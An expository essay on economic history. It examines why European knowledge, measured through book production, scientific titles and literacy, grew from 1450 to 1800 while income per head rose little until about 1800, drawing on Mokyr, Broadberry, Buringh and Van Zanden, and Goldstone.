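# Why European Knowledge Grew for Centuries Before Incomes Took Off, 1450–1800

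## What grew early, what grew late, and why the gap matters

Economic historians have long tried to explain why European knowledge grew for some three and a half centuries before incomes took off. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by the 1450s. Nicolaus Copernicus's book placing the sun, rather than the Earth, at the centre of the planetary system came out in Nuremberg in 1543, according to EBSCO's *De Revolutionibus*. The Royal Society, a London body for natural philosophy, as science was then called, first met on 28 November 1660, and Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica* appeared under its imprimatur in 1687. Thomas Newcomen's first steam engine was built near Dudley, in the English Midlands, in 1712. Its theory came directly from the experiments of seventeenth-century scientists, according to the Science Museum Group's *Newcomen Atmospheric Engine*, while its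 construction relied on the older skills of carpenters, stonemasons and blacksmiths.

Income per person began to grow fast only around 1800. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) is a popular background paper to the economics prize that the historian Joel Mokyr shared with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. It plots income per person in England and Sweden from 1300 to 1700 and shows almost no long-run growth, although the period includes the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Over the past 200 years, income per person in the two countries has grown by about 1.5 percent a year, doubling roughly every 47 years.

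The gap matters partly because much economic thinking treats new knowledge as the source of long-run growth. If that is right, we need to explain why incomes rose so little during three centuries of new knowledge. The question also arises today, because artificial intelligence may speed up research. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) likened AI to an excellent research assistant and listed slow-moving institutions among the things that could go wrong. In an interview, Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), he said it would be "rash and irresponsible" to predict AI's effects this early, and compared the question to asking Newcomen how his engine would change the world.

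### Terms

GDP per head is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, corrected for price changes and divided by its population. If a village's harvest and population both double, its GDP doubles but its GDP per head stays the same. "Takeoff" here means the point at which growth in GDP per head speeds up and stays fast, which in Britain was about 1800.

A real wage is what a day's or a year's pay buys. If a bricklayer's labourer earns twice what his grandfather earned, but bread, ale and rent also cost twice as much, his real wage is the same as his grandfather's. Real wages and GDP per head can diverge because landlords or employers may take most of a gain in output, or because families may earn more in a year by working more days.

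Productivity is output for given amounts of land, labour and capital (economists call it total factor productivity). A farmer raises his productivity if he finds a better crop rotation and gets more wheat from the same field, plough and hours of work. If he gets more wheat by also working on Sundays, his productivity hasn't risen, because he has used more labour.

In a Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, land is fixed and higher income raises population, which then pushes income back down. When a farm begins to feed one family well, for example, more of the children survive. They divide the same fields, and a generation or two later each household eats about as well as the first one did before the good years. The farm's total output has grown, but its output per head has barely changed.

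The two remaining terms describe kinds of knowledge. In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2004) calls knowledge of how nature works propositional, knowledge of how to make or do something prescriptive, and the two together useful knowledge. That yeast gives off gas as it feeds on sugar is propositional knowledge; a recipe for bread is prescriptive. Mokyr's examples are the planet Neptune and the structure of DNA, which existed before anyone found them, and the diesel engine, which had to be invented. Patent law makes the same distinction, allowing a patent on an engine but not on a planet. Instructions can fail to work, but only a statement about nature can be wrong.

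People can have a lot of one kind of knowledge and little of the other. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, was no help in spinning thread. According to Econlib, James Hargreaves came up with the spinning jenny, a machine that let one worker spin several threads at once, by tinkering, and it rested on no broader scientific principle.

### The argument from the gap

The case that knowledge alone did not produce growth has three premises.

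1. From the 1450s to about 1800, Europe's useful knowledge grew a great deal.
2. For most of that time, GDP per head in Europe grew very slowly or not at all.
3. If growing knowledge were enough to make incomes grow fast, incomes would have grown fast during those centuries.

It follows that growing knowledge was not enough to make incomes take off. The logic is sound, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises, and each is open to some doubt.

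The first premise treats knowledge as one quantity. The number of printed books rose steeply after the 1450s, but that number includes sermons and almanacs, and even a count of scientific works doesn't show whether the science was useful to a miner or a dyer. Mokyr holds that it mostly wasn't before 1750, when people made iron without metallurgy and farmed without soil science. If he is right, one can argue that the kind of knowledge that matters for economic growth was still scarce in 1700, despite the increase in books.

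The second premise is that incomes grew, but slowly. Mokyr cites estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison that GDP per head grew by 0.15 percent a year in Western Europe between 1500 and 1820, and by about 0.28 percent in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Over 320 years, the lower rate raises income by about 60 percent and the higher one multiplies it by nearly two and a half. At the modern rate of 1.5 percent, income would have grown more than a hundredfold over the same period.

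Early income figures are shaky, but Mokyr shows without them that fast growth must be recent. British income per person in 1890 was about $4,100 in 1990 prices, and it grew by 1.4 percent a year over the following years. Had it grown that fast for the previous 300 years, the average person in 1590 would have lived on $61 a year, which is absurdly little. The calculation does not show whether income grew slowly or not at all in the earlier centuries.

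The third premise seems to us the weakest, because it contains an unstated time limit. Someone who believes that knowledge is sufficient may reply that it raises incomes slowly, or that it raises them once there is enough of it, and that Europe reached that point around 1800. The dates are consistent with either reply. The argument therefore establishes only that the knowledge Europeans had before about 1800 did not by itself make incomes grow fast within the time available, which is a narrower claim than its usual wording suggests.

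### Why the lag cannot show that knowledge was necessary

One thing is sufficient for another if it always brings the other about, and necessary if the other never happens without it. Flour is necessary for bread but not sufficient, because flour can sit in a cupboard without anyone baking it.

Europe between 1450 and 1800 seems to show that knowledge is not sufficient for fast growth, since knowledge grew for centuries before incomes took off. The same record does not settle whether knowledge is necessary. Refuting that claim would require a case of fast growth without knowledge, and European knowledge was rising the whole time. When growth finally came, a large stock of knowledge was in place, but so were coal mines, Atlantic trade and the British Parliament. The dates given above are therefore also consistent with the view that coal caused the takeoff and science had nothing to do with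 it.

To test whether knowledge was necessary for growth, we need to compare places or periods that differed in how much they had but were otherwise alike. Such comparisons are hard to find, and many familiar ones, such as Britain and France, test something else. Mokyr lists gas lighting, chlorine bleaching, the Jacquard loom and the continuous paper-making machine among inventions made on the Continent that British firms were first to apply on a wide scale. He doubts that Britain had more propositional knowledge than its neighbours. If he is right, the difference between Britain and France suggests what was needed besides knowledge, but not how Britain would have fared with less knowledge.

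Mokyr argues that Imperial Rome and the medieval cities of Italy and Flanders grew rich mainly through commerce, and that a society can do this for decades or even centuries with little new technology. So not all growth requires new knowledge. The claim to test is that growth requires it to be fast and not stop. In the lecture text quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), Mokyr supports this claim by arguing that the other sources of growth run into diminishing returns. Opening trade between two regions brings a large gain at first, but each further cut in the cost of trading brings a smaller one. He thinks the same holds for adding capital and improving institutions. This argument is plausible but theoretical, and testing the claim requires a comparison across periods.

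In his 2004 chapter, Mokyr uses the phrase "necessary but insufficient condition" about single techniques. He argues that every technique requires some minimum knowledge of nature before anyone can invent it, but that having this knowledge does not guarantee that anyone will. For some techniques, the minimum is only knowing that they work. In those cases the knowledge is necessary almost by definition, which is little evidence that a whole economy needs science to grow.

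### How long the lag was

The length of the lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. Two end points are commonly used. One is the first sustained rise in English productivity, which *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) dates to 1600. The other is the start of fast growth in income per person, around 1800.

| Starting point | Years to first productivity growth (1600) | Years to fast income growth (about 1800) |
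|---|---|---|
| Printing, 1450s | about 150 | about 350 |
| Copernicus, 1543 | about 60 | about 260 |
| Royal Society, 1660 | came after it | about 140 |
| Newton's *Principia*, 1687 | came after it | about 110 |
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | came after it | about 90 |

The lags differ enough to need different explanations. A lag of 350 years suggests that something large was missing from European society, while the 90 years from the first working engine to fast growth look more like the time it ordinarily takes to build and improve machines. If productivity did start to rise in 1600, as in the middle column, neither the Royal Society nor Newton can have started it, whatever they contributed later.

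The choice of starting date depends on which knowledge one thinks mattered. Starting with Gutenberg emphasizes the spread of all kinds of knowledge, while starting with Newcomen emphasizes its use in machines. The end date is also open to dispute. Mokyr places the full swing of growth after 1815, but Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, doubts that there is a single date. In *Why progress was so slow, for so long*, he points to farm improvements in England at least a century before the Industrial Revolution and to London's growth from the mid-1500s. He recommends looking at total GDP instead of GDP per head, because population growth hides early progress in the per-head figures. His charts show world GDP growth speeding up gradually throughout history, with no long pause followed by a jump. He concedes that most of the early numbers are reconstructions from scant evidence.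 Total GDP also doesn't measure living standards, since it can rise for centuries without the typical person living any better.

### The candidate explanations

Historians and economists have proposed seven main explanations for the gap.

1. Incomes rose more than the estimates suggest, because the records are thin and price indexes largely miss new and better goods.
2. Output did grow, but population grew along with it and spread the gain over more people.
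3. Knowledge, population or skill had to build up to a certain level before growth could turn fast.
4. Natural philosophers and craftsmen worked too far apart for theory to improve technique, or technique to improve theory.
5. The people who could have used the knowledge could not cheaply find it, obtain it or understand it.
6. Europe had too few highly skilled people who could turn an idea into a machine that worked and sold.
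7. Guilds, rulers and laws protected old ways of working and gave inventors too little reward.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Mokyr's account, as the Nobel Prize background paper presents it, combines the poor connection between theory and craft, Britain's supply of skilled artisans, and a Parliament that made change harder to block.

Crawford's history of the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk, has a similar mixture. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636. Inventors had working machines by the late 1700s, but one observer reported around 1800 that a single workman named Stevenson had built nearly all the threshing machines in England, and wide adoption took several more decades. A medieval inventor would have had no precision tools, investors or patent office. Metal was expensive, roads were bad, and labourers who feared for their work might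 have smashed the machine. Crawford does not rank these obstacles, and one machine would be too little evidence for a ranking.

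## How much European knowledge grew between 1450 and 1800

Nobody can count what Europeans knew in 1450 or 1800, so economic historians mostly count books. *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and Van Zanden 2009) provides the best-known estimates, which cover manuscripts and printed books in Western Europe from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Output grew by about one percent a year over those thirteen centuries. Europe had printing presses for only the last 350 years of that period, so book production was growing long before Gutenberg.

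The number of books is a rough measure of useful knowledge, and the timing of growth depends on which books are counted. The total number of books rose most steeply before 1600, but in England the number of scientific and technical titles began growing faster only around 1750, much closer to the takeoff in incomes.

### Counting titles and assuming print runs

Buringh and Van Zanden estimated how many manuscripts scribes produced in the centuries before printing. They started from a sample of surviving manuscripts and applied a series of corrections, because some regions and periods are over-represented in the sample.

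The estimate for printed books is the number of titles multiplied by an average number of copies per title. The titles come from library catalogues and from national inventories of editions, known as short-title catalogues. The number of copies is an assumption based on earlier research. It rises from an average of 100 per title in the 1450s to 500 by 1500, and then more slowly to 1,000 by 1800. If the catalogues list 200 titles for a decade and the assumed print run is 500, the estimate for that decade is 100,000 copies.

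The definition of a title matters too. According to Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*, Buringh and Van Zanden class a work of more than 49 pages as a book and anything shorter as a pamphlet. They count each new edition or translation as a new title, but not an exact reprint. A prayer book with thirty editions therefore adds thirty titles, although it may add nothing to what anyone knew.

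The early figures depend heavily on the assumed print runs. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* cites a commentary on the Epistles and Gospels that went through more than 100 editions between 1472 and 1500. The bibliographer Frederick Goff assumed 400 copies per edition, for a total of more than 40,000. The total would be about 10,000 at 100 copies per edition and 50,000 at 500.

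Buringh and Van Zanden regard their totals for printed books as lower bounds. They make no allowance for books that have vanished without trace, they leave out series publications, and they assume low print runs, even though some Bibles, prayer books and school primers were printed in runs of more than 100,000. Their manuscript figures do include a correction for losses, so the true jump in book production after 1450 was probably larger than their estimates suggest.

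### The jump came early

The table gives the estimates by century from the data for Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, a chart in a children's encyclopedia that cites Buringh and Van Zanden's article as the source of the figures. The last column, calculated from these estimates, shows the constant yearly growth rate that would turn one century's total into the next.

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books | Yearly growth since the previous century |
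|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 0.77 million | none | 1.3% |
| 13th | 1.8 million | none | 0.8% |
| 14th | 2.7 million | none | 0.4% |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million | 1.9% |
| 16th | no estimate | 217 million | 2.5% |
| 17th | no estimate | 532 million | 0.9% |
| 18th | no estimate | 984 million | 0.6% |

European presses printed almost 200 times as many books in the eighteenth century as scribes had copied in the fifteenth. In 1550 alone they printed about 3 million books, more than all the manuscripts produced in the whole of the fourteenth century.

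Growth in book output slowed after the sixteenth century. Output rose about twelvefold from the fifteenth century to the sixteenth, less than two and a half times from the sixteenth to the seventeenth, and less than twofold from the seventeenth to the eighteenth. By then it was growing at about half the rate of the twelfth century, when Europe had no printing presses.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* presents the same estimates differently. AI Impacts is a research project that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It fitted one exponential curve to book output up to 1500 and another to output afterwards, and found that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Dividing 70 by a doubling time gives the approximate growth rate in percent, so this is a change from about 0.7 percent a year to about 1.6 percent. (AI Impacts' summary dates the printing press to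 1492, which is a slip. Its own background section gives 1439.)

The rate of 1.6 percent is a fair average for the whole period after 1500, but it includes the jump in output during the first century of printing. Comparing only the sixteenth century with the eighteenth excludes that jump and gives growth of about 0.8 percent a year, or a doubling about every 92 years. That is only a little faster than the rate AI Impacts found for the age of manuscripts. About 0.2 percentage points of this annual growth come from the assumption that print runs doubled between 1500 and 1800. Printing seems to have raised book output very sharply once, and to have had a much smaller effect on how fast it grew afterwards.

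AI Impacts calls its manuscript estimates "extremely non-robust" because they rest on so many correction factors, and thinks they could overstate or understate the change in growth rate. It found that the total for 1500 was 180 years ahead of the earlier trend, meaning that growth at the old pace would have taken 180 years to reach it. But the totals for 900 and 1200 were also ahead of trend, by 161 and 134 years, and no new machine explains those jumps. Because the observations are a century apart, a jump of this size may have been a gradual rise that nobody alive at the time would have noticed.

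The causes of growth in book production seem to have changed around 1450. Buringh and Van Zanden found that the numbers of monasteries and universities, together with the share of people living in towns, account for almost 60 percent of the variation in medieval book production per head. Monasteries mattered most in the early centuries, and universities and lay readers mattered more later. For the period after 1450, Buringh and Van Zanden give more weight to the market.

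Because the population grew, copies per head rose less than total output. Total output rose four and a half times between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, but if Western Europe's population doubled over that period, for example, copies per head rose only a little more than twofold. National averages also hide large regional differences. Buringh and Van Zanden think that northern Italy, or northern France including Paris, would rank far above most countries in books per head if they could be measured separately.

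Britain's figures fit poorly with the idea that book output predicts economic growth. AI Impacts quotes a total of 89.3 million books published in Great Britain from 1650 to 1700, and almost exactly the same number from 1700 to 1750. Book output thus did not grow over that century, even though British income per person would take off around 1800.

### How far the price of books fell

Buringh and Van Zanden attribute the growth after 1450 mainly to cheaper books. Prices fell fast from the 1470s, so people who could already read bought more books, and others had a better reason to learn to read. The larger market then allowed printers to cut prices further.

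Estimates of the fall in the cost of books range from threefold to more than three-hundredfold because they measure different things. The largest compares the cost of printing with that of copying by hand. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins per gathering of pages to set up and print a translation of Plato's *Dialogues*. A scribe might have charged one florin per gathering, but for a single copy, while the press produced 1,025. Our World in Data therefore puts the fall in cost per copy at 341-fold. The saving depends on the number of copies printed, since a customer who wanted only three would have paid the printer as much as the scribe.

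The economic historian Gregory Clark found that the daily wage of English building craftsmen, divided by the price of a standard book, rose twentyfold in the first 200 years of printing. For the Netherlands, van Zanden's series of real book prices drops from between 100 and 120 in the 1460s and 1470s to about 20 by 1485, roughly a fivefold fall. For Europe as a whole, *How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2017) cites a fall of nearly two thirds between 1450 and 1500. The smaller figures are the better guide to what readers gained, since buyers paid for paper and binding as well as for copying.

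We know much less about book prices before printing. Clark found only 32 price quotations for English books from before 1450, and he could not properly adjust for each manuscript's size and quality. These few prices suggest that books had already become much cheaper around 1350. The economist Timothy Irwin links that drop to the spread of papermaking, as paper replaced costlier parchment. If he is right, printing may have continued a fall in prices that had already begun. AI Impacts considers the evidence too poor to settle whether it did.

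### Literacy and numeracy

More books would matter little for useful knowledge if the same few people owned all of them. Literacy rates would help show whether more people were reading, and Buringh and Van Zanden have a series for Western European countries from 1451 to 1800. According to Baselight's *Charting The “Rise Of The West”*, a description of the dataset, they calculated the rates from the number of books bought per head and the price of books, not from direct evidence of who could read.

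The calculation needs an assumption about how readers respond to prices. Buringh and Van Zanden took an elasticity of 1.4 from present-day economic research, which means that each reader buys about 1.4 percent more books when prices fall by one percent. They attributed the remaining growth in purchases to new readers.

Suppose the price of books halves while purchases per person rise fivefold. The standard formula uses a price elasticity of 1.4, so each reader now buys 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as many books. The share of people who can read must then have risen by a factor of 5/2.6, or about 1.9. With an elasticity of 1, it would have risen by a factor of 2.5. There is no obvious reason to assume that fifteenth-century merchants responded to prices as modern book buyers do.

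The literacy series is therefore a transformation of the book series. If a chart shows literacy and book consumption rising together, the agreement comes from how the literacy series was calculated, and it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence that knowledge was spreading. In *Book production and the onset of modern economic growth*, Baten and van Zanden (2007) openly use book production per head as a proxy for advanced literacy, because direct figures are lacking for much of the period from 1450 to 1913. The proxy may be a good one, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the book counts either.

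Two other measures do not depend on the book trade. One is the share of people who signed marriage registers or court records with their name rather than a mark. This is an imperfect test of literacy, because some people learned to sign and little else, while others could read but had never learned to write.

The other measure is age-heaping, which Brian A'Hearn, Joerg Baten and Dorothee Crayen used to build an index of numeracy. People who are unsure of their age, or not used to working with numbers, tend to give a round figure such as 40 or 45. If nobody rounded, about a fifth of adults would give an age ending in 0 or 5. If half of the adults in a register do so, about three in eight of them must have rounded, assuming that those who round always pick a multiple of five. The method needs only a list of ages, so it is useful where no signatures survive. It can mislead where a clerk guessed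 people's ages, and counting one's years takes much less arithmetic than engineering or navigation.

Evidence of this sort is better than estimates derived from book sales for showing that ordinary Europeans became more literate or numerate in these centuries, because those estimates add no information beyond the sales figures.

### Scientific and technical works

Most early printed books had nothing to do with nature or technique. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar used machine learning to sort English books from the late 1400s to 1700 by topic, and found that almost all the earliest ones were religious. The range of topics widened sharply after 1500. Useful knowledge in print may have grown faster than printed material as a whole in the first century or two, because it started from so little.

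The best source for the later period is the English Short Title Catalogue, which lists works printed in England and works in English printed elsewhere. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick 2026) uses a version with 285,985 distinct titles from 1600 to 1800. To test whether science and technique began to stimulate each other, Koschnick first sorted the whole catalogue by subject. Librarians had already labelled some of the works, and he trained a language model on those to classify the rest. This is feasible because English title pages of the time averaged about 55 words and read like short abstracts.

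Nine of his subject classes cover science and technique.

| Subject | Titles, 1600–1800 |
|---|---|
| Technical instructions for trades | 1,632 |
| Encyclopedias and dictionaries | 1,352 |
| Mathematics | 1,345 |
| Technical instructions for agriculture | 1,288 |
| Navigation | 964 |
| Astronomy | 907 |
| Applied physics | 822 |
| Chemistry | 370 |
| Scientific instruments | 367 |
| Total | 9,047 |

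The total is 3.2 percent of the catalogue. Mathematics, astronomy, applied physics and chemistry together make up 1.2 percent, or about 17 titles a year in England over two centuries.

These figures exclude patents, which Koschnick keeps in a separate file of 12,722 short descriptions dating from 1700 to the mid-nineteenth century. Elsewhere in his paper he gives larger totals of 6,266 works of propositional knowledge and 4,784 of prescriptive knowledge. Patents can account for at most a small part of the difference, because he counts them as prescriptive and most of the extra works are propositional. Even the larger totals together make up less than 4 percent of the catalogue.

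The share depends on which works are counted. Koschnick leaves out medicine and biology because he wants fields that could plausibly have helped mechanical invention, so 3.2 percent understates how much of English publishing was science. But he includes encyclopedias and dictionaries, many of which must have repeated what was in other books. Without them the share falls to 2.7 percent. Either way, scientific and technical works were a small part of what English printers produced, so we can't learn much about them from changes in the total number of books.

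Scientific and technical titles both grew slowly in number after 1700, then markedly faster from about the middle of the century. Technical titles, including patents, sped up the most, and their share of all publications rose continuously from the early 1700s. Koschnick points out that this pattern closely follows the timing of the Industrial Revolution. He leaves the years before 1650 out of his main analysis because he found too few relevant titles and too much disruption from the English Civil War. Scientific publishing jumped after 1649, which he links to the groups of experimenters from which the Royal Society grew.

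The length of the lag between knowledge and income depends on which books are counted. The total number of books grew fastest in the century after Gutenberg, more than 200 years before incomes took off. English technical titles grew fastest starting around 1750, which shortens the lag to some fifty years. Technical titles seem to us the more relevant measure, because an instruction book for dyers has a clearer connection to output than a volume of sermons. But they are also less secure evidence, since the series covers only England and begins in 1600, and a growing economy may itself have created the demand for technical books.

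### Counting people instead of books

Jara-Figueroa and his co-authors used two collections of biographies of people who are still well known, one drawn from Wikipedia and the other from printed encyclopedias in six languages. For each period, they calculated how many of these people were born per year for every billion people in the world. The figure was flat for about 1,500 years, then rose by more than half when printing arrived. When they looked only at the kinds of people who dominated the earlier record, such as political and religious leaders, they found no such increase. The increase came largely from scientists and artists.

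Jara-Figueroa and colleagues compared cities to test whether printing affected the number of famous people born in them. Printing spread outward from Mainz, so cities nearer to Mainz tended to get a press sooner. The researchers used distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press from that of a city's wealth or size, arguing that distance could affect the number of famous births only through printing. Cities that had a press by 1500 had more famous scientists and artists born in them, but not significantly more political leaders. The assumption about distance is open to doubt, since cities near Mainz were also close to the Rhine's trade routes.

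A more serious problem is that printing also affects who is remembered. An astronomer whose work circulated in 500 printed copies is far more likely to have a Wikipedia page today than an equally good one who left a single manuscript. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues accept this, and their main claim is that each new medium changes the historical record. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the increase was in science and how much was in the survival of scientists' names. Even if all of it was in science, a rise of about half in remembered people per head is small compared with a twelvefold rise in books.

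### Truth, novelty and use

Counting the titles in a catalogue gives false books the same weight as true ones. Suction pumps cannot lift water more than about ten metres, but followers of Aristotle held that nature abhors a vacuum, which seemed to imply that a pump could lift water to any height. A treatise containing this mistaken theory and one correcting it would each add one title to applied physics, although a mine owner who trusted the first would have been worse off than one who had read neither.

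New titles need not contain new ideas either. Koschnick quotes the title page of George Gordon's *A compendium of algebra* (1728), which offers rules for solving simple, quadratic and cubic equations to any reader "without a master". These rules were old, though the book may have been very useful to a young surveyor. To measure novelty, Koschnick therefore compared the wording of each title with that of earlier and later titles in its field.

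A catalogue also doesn't record what people did with a book. Koschnick removes duplicate editions, so a farming manual that sold for decades counts as much as one that nobody bought. Much technical knowledge was never printed. Some inventors kept their processes secret, and a millwright's apprentice learned largely by watching his master work.

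## How incomes before 1800 are estimated, and what the estimates show

No European government calculated its country's GDP before 1800, so economic historians estimate it from farm accounts, tax receipts, wills and wage books. Few countries have enough of these records. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, the largest collection of long-run income figures, covers 169 countries, but the centre's announcement of the release, *The Maddison Project* (2024), mentions only 13 with estimates from the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. According to *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*, the collection includes 11 European countries for 1750 and five for the 1300s.

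Historians estimate early incomes in two main ways. They divide a country's total output by its population, or they divide wages by prices. The two methods give very different results for England. Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, works mainly from wages. He finds no upward trend in income anywhere before 1800, and thinks most English people in 1813 lived no better than hunter-gatherers had. The output estimates show English income per head roughly doubling between the 1450s and the 1800s.

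### Adding up output

*British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest output estimates, covering England up to 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. Broadberry describes the method in *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022). For each crop, the team multiplied the acreage by the yield per acre. For livestock, they multiplied the number of animals by the share that were producing and by the yield per producing animal. The data come from manor accounts up to 1492, inventories of farmers' estates from 1553 to 1720, and farmers' own accounts after that.

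No source for farm output covers 1492 to 1553. Broadberry and colleagues assumed that food consumption depended on income and prices as it did before and after this period, and calculated farm output from the wages and prices of the time. Their farm output estimates for these sixty years, when printing was spreading, are therefore based largely on wages.

For industry, they used customs records of wool and cloth exports, a reconstruction of England's blast furnaces, and receipts from a duty on tin. They inferred leather and food processing from the farm figures, and housebuilding from population and the growth of towns. They measured printing by the number of titles the British Library lists, so a very small part of the income series is a count of books. They assumed that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as population, so the estimates can't show any improvement in housing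 per head.

To combine the sectors, they took each sector's weight from a table of the British economy in 1841 and worked backwards using the output and price series. They then divided by population. For the years before 1541, they had to infer population from the number of tenants on a sample of manors.

### Dividing wages by prices

The wage method needs fewer sources. A historian can calculate a real wage from records of day wages and the price of a fixed basket of goods, such as bread, ale, cloth and fuel. In the 1950s Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins published an annual series of real wages for English building workers, going back to the thirteenth century.

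To estimate a family's yearly income from a labourer's daily pay, a historian has to know how many days the labourer worked and what the rest of his family earned. Estimating GDP also requires figures for rents and profits. These figures are scarce, so many historians have used the real wage alone as a substitute for GDP per head.

### England grew in bursts

The table shows Broadberry's growth rates in percent a year. The last column shows the resulting level of income per head at the end of each period, counting each period as 50 years and rounding to the nearest five.

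| Period | GDP | Population | GDP per head | Level (1450s = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450s–1500s | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 110 |
| 1500s–1550s | 0.51 | 0.65 | −0.14 | 100 |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 110 |
| 1600s–1650s | 0.41 | 0.51 | −0.10 | 105 |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.82 | 160 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 175 |
| 1750s–1800s | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 215 |
| 1800s–1850s | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.74 | 315 |

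In the first two centuries after Gutenberg, English income per head hardly changed. It then rose by about half in fifty years, while the population shrank slightly. After 1700 both grew, but income per head grew much more slowly than in the previous fifty years.

Broadberry puts British income at around $800 a head before the plague of 1348 and around $3,000 in the mid-nineteenth century. These are 1990 international dollars, which correct for differences in prices between countries and over time. About $400 is the lowest average one would expect in any society. The Maddison figures now use 2011 prices, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, so they are not comparable with these amounts. The average doesn't show how many people stayed poor. About 40 percent of the English lived at bare subsistence just before the plague, and about 20 percent still did in the nineteenth century.

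### The rest of Europe

Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) found that before the nineteenth century, particular European countries had episodes of growth, often lasting decades, and also substantial declines. They reject the view that Europe stagnated in this period. The next table combines dates and figures from Goldstone (2021), *Dating the Great Divergence*, and Broadberry (2016), *The Characteristics of Modern Economic Growth Revisited*.

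| Economy | Main rise in GDP per head | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | 56% from the 1540s to the 1590s | No lasting gain until the 1760s; 4% above the 1590s level in 1800–07 |
| Central and northern Italy | 1370s to 1420s | 20% lower in 1570 than in 1450; the same in 1750 as in 1500 |
| Spain | 1460s to 1590s | Decline until the 1680s |

Holland, the province around Amsterdam, became rich two centuries before Britain's takeoff. Italian incomes were well above England's in 1450 but had fallen below them by 1750. A European average would therefore combine a Dutch boom with an Italian decline, neither of which resembles stagnation.

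The Italian and Spanish figures are less secure than the English and Dutch ones because too few output records survive. Historians instead estimate farm output from wages and prices, and the rest of the economy from the share of people living in towns. Most European estimates for the years before 1800, including those for France and Germany, rely on this approach, according to van Zanden and Bolt in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* (2021). Broadberry and colleagues also used wages and prices to estimate English farm output between 1492 and 1553.

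Van Zanden and Bolt think the short-cut method understates growth, because it uses only three to five independent series and leaves out new products and industries. They can check this for England, where both methods are possible. Between 1250 and 1820, English income per head rose by about 50 percent according to the short-cut estimates of Alessandro Nuvolari and Mattia Ricci, and by 150 percent according to Broadberry and colleagues, who added up output. In 2016, though, Broadberry wrote that another historian's short-cut estimates for Britain and Holland were close to the direct ones. The size of the bias seems to depend on how historians apply the short-cut method, but some of Italy's apparent stagnation may well be due to the method.

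### Days worked and family earnings

A historian who estimates annual income by multiplying the day wage by a fixed number of working days, say 250, will miss any change in how much people worked.

Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) avoided having to assume how many days people worked by using the pay of workers hired by the year. Their approach also gives a rough estimate of how many days day labourers worked. If a man on a yearly contract earned as much as a day labourer would earn in 180 days, the day labourer probably found work for about 180 days a year, since otherwise one kind of job would have paid much better than the other. The comparison is imperfect because workers on yearly contracts may have accepted less money in return for security or for board and lodging.

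Broadberry uses their figures for days worked when he divides English growth into its sources. He attributes 0.10 percentage points of yearly growth between the 1450s and the 1640s to extra days. He gives labour a weight of 0.4, so the number of days worked per person must have grown by about 0.25 percent a year, or some 60 percent in total. GDP per head did not rise over the same period. If these figures are right, English people in 1640 were working far more than their ancestors had for about the same income. A series of day wages would therefore show a steep decline over those two centuries, even though output per head was flat.

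Extra work explains much less of the burst after 1650. Between the 1640s and the 1690s, GDP per head grew by 0.88 percent a year, and additional days account for about a fifth of that. Over half came from higher productivity. (Estimates that derive productivity from wages and population put its first sustained rise earlier, around 1600.)

Family earnings are another source of disagreement. Goldstone describes how a boom in exports of lighter woollen cloth after 1650 drew many people into spinning and weaving for merchants. If a farm labourer's wife took up spinning, the family's income rose, but a series based on his wage would not show the increase.

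Goldstone reports that the yearly wages follow the output estimates closely from 1250 to about 1670, and then fall behind them until after 1800. Landlords and employers may have taken most of the later gains, or the output estimates may be too high for the eighteenth century, as Goldstone believes.

### Leaving the farm

Occupations provide evidence about the economy that depends less on prices. If the share of workers who farm falls, each farmer must be producing more, unless the country is importing more food or people are eating less.

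Broadberry puts the share of England's workers in farming at 57 percent in 1381, 58 percent in 1522 and 39 percent in 1700. The share then fell slowly, to 37 percent of British workers in 1759 and 32 percent in 1801. Most of the movement out of farming therefore happened before the classic Industrial Revolution. The series has no figure between 1522 and 1700, so it can't show in which decades of that period the share fell.

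This shift from farming to industry did not make England much richer at first. Between 1522 and 1700, the industrial workforce grew by 0.66 percent a year, but output per industrial worker grew by only 0.07 percent a year. Output per industrial worker grew much faster between 1801 and 1851, at 1.23 percent a year. The occupational record is good evidence that the English economy changed early, but it doesn't show that incomes took off early.

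### When growth began

Goldstone, a sociologist, argues that modern growth began only around 1800, and calls earlier bursts of growth "efflorescences". In his account, a set of improvements in farming, trade or manufacturing makes a society richer for a few decades. The gains then run out, and population growth prevents any further rise in income per head. Holland's golden age fits this description well. For England, he finds that almost all growth in income per head between the 1270s and the 1750s came in two half-centuries, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, and population fell in both.

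He adds that if population had kept growing at 0.6 percent a year after 1650, nearly all of the second gain would have disappeared. This calculation holds total output fixed, but the extra people would have added to output, so the loss per head would have been smaller.

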